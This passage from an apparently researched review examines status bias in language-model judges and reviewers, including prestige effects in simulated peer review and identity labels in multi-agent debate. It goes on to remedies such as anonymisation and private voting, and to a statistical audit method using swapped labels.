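| GPT-4o-mini | 15.6% | 6.9% | 77.4% |
| Mistral Small | 14.3% | 4.4% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 95.1% |

Most ratings didn't change, but among those that did, all nine models favored the higher-ranked university more often. Senior researchers also usually got higher ratings than undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications at top venues got higher ratings than those with none. Some reviews mentioned the university openly, such as one by QwQ that included the line, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

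Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated a finer rating by weighting each possible score by the probability the model gave it. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B favored the higher-ranked university in 60.9% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 25.8%. This suggests a preference that is not visible in whole-number ratings. But a difference of 0.01 on a ten-point scale was enough to count as favoring a university, so the percentages show the direction of the preference but give little indication of its size.

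The effect on decisions was estimated using an acceptance threshold based on ratings without author details. With QwQ, 21.4% of rejected papers became acceptable when they came from a higher-ranked university, but so did 17.5% when they came from a lower-ranked one. Among accepted papers, 3.2% fell below the threshold with the higher-ranked university and 7.9% with the lower-ranked one. If these percentages refer to the 126 papers in each group, the university's rank made a difference of about five rejected papers and six accepted ones.

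*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects with many more repetitions. GPT-4o-mini gave 402,500 responses as an editor and a reviewer of ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. The researchers attributed the papers to authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious universities in the same states. The model had recognized who had really written six of the papers, so the researchers changed the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

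A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%, though this is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Showing any author's name and university lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with anonymous papers, a larger effect than that of prestige.

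These ten papers had already passed review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline submissions, which is plausible, but their study didn't test it. They also had no human reviewers for comparison, but they cite a randomized trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced the acceptance rate for authors from top institutions, so human reviewers may well have a similar bias. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) reviews several other simulations in which language models favored elite institutions and prominent authors.

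Adding more reviewers would not remove this kind of bias, even if they never read each other's reviews. Suppose a borderline paper has a 50% chance of a favorable review, and affiliation with a famous university raises that to 55%. With three independent reviewers, the chance of a favorable majority rises from 50% to 57.5%, so voting increases the advantage from 5 to 7.5 percentage points. This is an inference from arithmetic, but it fits the results of Jin and colleagues, where decisions moved further from the baseline as more reviewers learned that the authors were famous.

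## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

Developers can remove a title without losing anything useful if it carries no information about who is right. They can also collect the judges' verdicts before any discussion, use different models instead of different role names, or tell judges to ignore status. Much of the evidence for these remedies is indirect because it concerns other biases, or agents that answer questions rather than judge answers.

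### Hiding who wrote each message

Anonymisation removes names and titles from the shared history, so a judge reads each message without knowing who wrote it. *When Identity Skews Debate* tests a narrower version, which hides from an agent which answer is its own and which is a peer's. In groups of five copies of one model, each agent answered a question, saw one peer's answer, and then answered again. The standard prompt labels the two earlier answers as the agent's own and another agent's, while the anonymised prompt numbers them and puts them in random order.

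The bias measure covers only cases where the agent and its peer disagreed. Conformity is the share of these in which the agent adopts the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. Then

gap = conformity − obstinacy,

identity bias coefficient = gap with labels − gap without labels.

The subtraction matters because an agent may adopt a peer's answer that it already found plausible, and that would happen without labels too. A positive coefficient means that the labels push the agent towards its peer, and a negative one means that they push it towards its own answer. These are the results on professional medicine questions:

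| Model | Gap with labels | Gap without labels | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.584 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.408 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.307 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.200 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.082 | −0.067 | −0.015 |

With labels, Qwen 2.5 32B adopted its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements, compared with 51% without them. Across four sets of questions, 18 of the 20 coefficients were positive, but the smaller ones are weak evidence. Without labels, an agent has no obvious way to tell its own answer from an identical copy's, so the gap should be zero apart from chance. Llama's gap was −0.157, which suggests how large chance differences can be, and only 11 of the 20 coefficients are larger in size than that.

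In one of the printed examples, a baby has persistent diarrhoea after an infection. A Llama agent correctly chose a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also argued for a problem with milk sugar, but gave the letter for fructose intolerance as its answer. With labels, the agent repeated its own correct argument but switched to the peer's letter, whereas it kept its answer without them.

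The two prompts differ in more than the labels. In the standard prompt, the model is asked for an updated answer based on the other agents' opinions, and the peer's answer always comes last, which may itself favour the peer. This could also be why *Who Convinced Whom?* found the opposite in the same Llama model, which gave more weight to a text presented as its own.

Anonymisation made agents less likely to abandon a right answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one. For Qwen 2.5 32B on the medical questions, the rate of switching from a right answer to a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate of switching from a wrong answer to a peer's right one fell by 14.9%. Despite this difference, overall accuracy hardly changed in the three models for which the researchers compare it. They had expected this, because hiding labels adds no new evidence. The reason to anonymise is therefore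 to make verdicts depend more on the arguments, and developers shouldn't count on it to make them more accurate.

An obvious drawback of anonymisation is that a panel can no longer follow a member who knows more. The researchers tested this by giving five agents different personas, including a doctor and a general assistant. On medical questions, agents adopted the doctor's answer in 52% of disagreements with labels and 35% without. They adopted the assistant's answer in 64% with labels and 43% without. Both rates fell by about a third, and the researchers conclude that anonymisation does not reduce experts' influence more than that of other agents.

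This is weak evidence about the effect of titles. The percentages could come from as few as 23 disagreements with the doctor and 14 with the assistant, and the two personas were about equally accurate when answering alone. The published prompts also never show an agent its peer's persona, so an agent could have recognised the doctor only from what the doctor wrote. If one judge on a panel is more reliable than the others, hiding all identities would also rule out the reliability rankings that seemed to help in the study by Kasprova and colleagues.

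Removing titles from the shared history changes only what the other judges see. Choi and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the titled agent's own tendency to keep its position, so a developer who accepts their account should also remove the title from that agent's prompt.

### Collecting verdicts before any discussion

If each judge gives its verdict before reading any messages from the other judges, their titles can't affect it, and the panel has independent verdicts to count. ChatEval's variant in which all agents speak at once achieves this only in the first round, because in later rounds each agent has read the others' messages.

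Ma and colleagues tested meta-judge panels, in which several models judge separately before another decides, but their tests did not include authority cues. The panels stayed much closer to a single judge's consistency than debates did, though this advantage was smallest in the bandwagon test. Ma and colleagues also report that bias fell further when the meta-judge wrote its own verdict than when it picked one of the judges' verdicts.

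A meta-judge could also react to titles, so the judgments it reads should not include them. A simple majority vote avoids this problem and doesn't require another model.

Judges who vote privately can't learn from one another. On the exam questions in *Who Convinced Whom?*, learning from one another added at most about one percentage point of accuracy. The gain could be larger in open comparisons, where one judge may notice a flaw that the others missed. The original ChatEval experiments don't show whether it is, because they compare a panel with a single judge rather than with a vote among separate judges. A cautious design would use the private vote as the official result, let the judges discuss only the items on which they disagree, and keep both verdicts to compare with human ones.

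Private verdicts don't help when the cue is attached to the answer, because every judge still reads the cue. A developer can delete an author's name and university before judging. But real references are part of what makes an answer good, so the developer would have to check the references, which takes more work than deleting them.

### Different models instead of different names

Copies of one model share its mistakes, whatever their role names. Different models should share fewer mistakes, which makes their agreement more informative. However, the debates run by Ma and colleagues show that adding a different model doesn't by itself make a panel more stable. The table shows how often their Qwen judge's verdict stayed the same when the prompt claimed that most people preferred one of the answers, measured after one round of debate.

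| Critic | MT-Bench | CALM preference data |
|---|---|---|
| None (single judge) | 72.8% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.1% | 66.5% |
| Copy of the main judge | 68.7% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 59.2% |

Llama was a better partner than a copy of the judge, while GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were worse. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so some of these differences could be chance, but no critic made the judge more consistent than it was alone on either dataset. The same study's agent that ignores answer order helped in debates, but it was built to remove only position bias.

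These results come from debate, where one model can persuade another to change its verdict. Different models are likely to be more useful when they vote privately, because their verdicts stay independent. The drawback is that a developer may have to include weaker judges. Three independent judges that are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% accuracy by majority vote, slightly worse than one judge that is right 80% of the time.

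### Telling judges to ignore status

An instruction takes the least effort of any remedy, since it adds only a sentence or two to the prompt. In an early test with judges, the default prompt used by Zheng and colleagues in 2023 told the judge not to favour certain names, but Claude-v1 still favoured "Assistant A".

Wang and colleagues designed more specific help for judges. One prompt encourages the judge to evaluate credentials and citations critically. Another gives the judge five worked examples for each type of bias. A third prompts the judge to reflect on its judgment but names no bias, so it would be useful when a developer doesn't know which biases to expect.

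Telling a model to ignore status may also make it dismiss good arguments. Vijjini and colleagues measured this in conversations between senior and junior agents, not in judging. They asked for no authority bias, a "Low" degree of it, or a "High" degree. Each cell below gives the persuasion rate for a junior persuader, then for a senior one.

| Model | No instruction | "High" | "Low" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
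| GPT-5 | 15.7%, 18.2% | 15.5%, 18.0% | 5.4%, 6.9% | 1.6%, 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5%, 26.6% | 19.8%, 25.9% | 17.3%, 22.4% | 15.8%, 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0%, 30.9% | 24.1%, 29.7% | 21.0%, 26.3% | 19.4%, 23.8% |

Asking for a high degree of authority bias left the gap between senior and junior persuaders almost unchanged in all three models. It should have widened the gap if the models were adjusting their response to status specifically. Asking for less authority bias made them harder for anyone to persuade. Vijjini and colleagues take the near-zero rates as a sign that GPT-5 is easy to control, but a judge that almost never changes its mind gains nothing from a discussion, so its developer could collect private verdicts instead. Subtracting an "expert" direction from a model's internal states raises a similar worry.

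### Keeping the roles without the titles

Developers assign judges different roles because judges with different instructions may notice different things. Chan and colleagues found some support for this in 2023. Their ChatGPT panel got five more of 80 questions right with varied roles than when every agent was an "Annotator". Accuracy peaked at 62.5% with three or four roles and declined with five.

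The comparison removed everything that distinguished the roles, so it is not evidence that titles matter. ChatEval's Critic can still question other people's judgments under the name "Participant B". The different view might come from the instruction, which the panel can keep. Choi and colleagues changed the title while keeping the description, which shows how easily the two can be separated.

The persona experiment in *When Identity Skews Debate* is a later, partial test of this combination. The five agents kept their personas as doctor, psychologist, mathematician, programmer and assistant, but the prompt hid whose answer was whose. The gap between conformity and obstinacy fell to between 0.055 and 0.083 in the three models tested. The identity bias coefficient was also smaller with varied personas than with identical ones (0.390 versus 0.584 for Qwen 2.5 32B). Hiding identities therefore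 seems to work with varied roles too, at least on medical questions.

More roles are not always better. Ma and colleagues used only two because they expected agents with similar outlooks to add little. Their preliminary tests also suggested that more agents and longer conversations made it harder for medium-sized models to follow instructions.

A developer who wants to know whether roles improve a panel's judgments could test three panels on the same human-labelled items: one with identical instructions and neutral names, one with varied instructions and neutral names, and one with varied instructions and titles. Comparing the first two panels would show the effect of varying the instructions, and comparing the last two would show the effect of adding titles.

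### An audit with swapped labels

Since remedies work differently in different models, an evaluator should test the judge that is actually in use. For an expert label on an answer, the test needs four runs of each item:

1. Choose at least 100 pairs of answers like those the judge normally sees, including some with human verdicts. Randomise which answer comes first, then keep that order in every run of the pair.
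2. Label one answer as the work of a "human expert" and the other as the work of a "human author", and record the verdict.
3. Swap the labels and run the judge again.
4. Run an untitled control, with "human author" on both answers. Run it twice, to see how many verdicts change when the prompt does not.

If the judge picks the expert-labelled answer both times, even though the label has switched answers, its verdict has moved towards the label, whereas picking the other answer both times means it has moved away. An evaluator can test the effect of invented references like those of Ye and colleagues the same way, by attaching one to each answer in turn.

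To test the effect of a fellow judge's title, the evaluator shows the same message once under "Expert" and once under a neutral name such as "Reader", which serves as the untitled control.

Suppose that in 100 pairs, 10 verdicts move towards the expert label and 3 move away. If the label had no effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact paired test, also known as McNemar's exact test, asks how often 13 tosses would come out at least as lopsided as 10 to 3. There are 1 + 13 + 78 + 286 = 378 ways to get three heads or fewer, out of 2¹³ = 8,192 sequences. Doubling this to allow for a result in either direction gives

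p = 2 × 378 / 8,192 ≈ 0.09.

This is weak evidence of an effect, but it doesn't show that the judge is unbiased. If the evaluator had planned to test 200 pairs and the same rates held, the counts would be 20 and 6, with p ≈ 0.01. Counts of 20 and 2 changes in 100 pairs would be clear evidence, with p ≈ 0.0001.

By the same test, ChatEval's net gain of five correct verdicts from varied roles would not be significant at the 0.05 level. The p-value would be lowest if varied roles had corrected five verdicts and spoiled none, and even then it would be 2 / 2⁵, or about 0.06.

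### What the counts can hide

A net shift is the number of changes towards the label minus the number away from it. Very different judges can produce the same net shift, as these invented results for 100 pairs show:

| Towards the label | Away from it | Net shift | Total changed | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 22 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 32 | 18 | 82 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 | 1.00 |

The judge in the middle row changes most of its verdicts when the labels swap, so it is unreliable whether or not it favors experts. The judge in the last row has no net shift, but it may favor experts on some subjects and disfavor them on others. If only 5 verdicts change in the repeated control, where the prompt stays the same, 30 changes are unlikely to be random noise, and the evaluator should look at the results by subject.

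Ties need their own category because a title can change the number of ties without favouring either answer. If a title turns 12 firm verdicts into ties and 2 ties into firm verdicts, an analysis that leaves out ties would not show the change, but a paired test of 12 against 2 gives p ≈ 0.01. Counting ties as ordinary agreement or disagreement can also mislead. In the study by Choi and colleagues, a small overall rise for GPT-4o's Expert hid opposite movements on ties and firm verdicts. Swapping the labels on two answers can't reveal a change in the number of ties, since the expert label is present in both runs. The evaluator has to compare those runs with the untitled control.

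These counts don't show whether the verdicts got worse. To measure that, the evaluator needs human judgments of which answer is better. If people preferred one answer in each of the 20 pairs on which the judge followed the expert label, the judge was right on an average of 10 pairs per run, because the label was on the better answer in one run and the worse answer in the other. If it was right on 15 of the same pairs in the untitled control, it got five fewer right with the label. If it was right on only 10, the label changed its verdicts without making them worse on average. The loss could be larger in practice, where nobody assigns labels at random. If only the worse answers had the expert label, the judge would get all 20 pairs wrong, and the loss in the first case would be 15.

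When a colleague's title changes from "Reader" to "Expert", the evaluator can count the verdicts that go from right to wrong and those that go from wrong to right, then apply the same paired test. Human labels also contain mistakes, so the evaluator should ideally measure harm on items where several people independently agreed.
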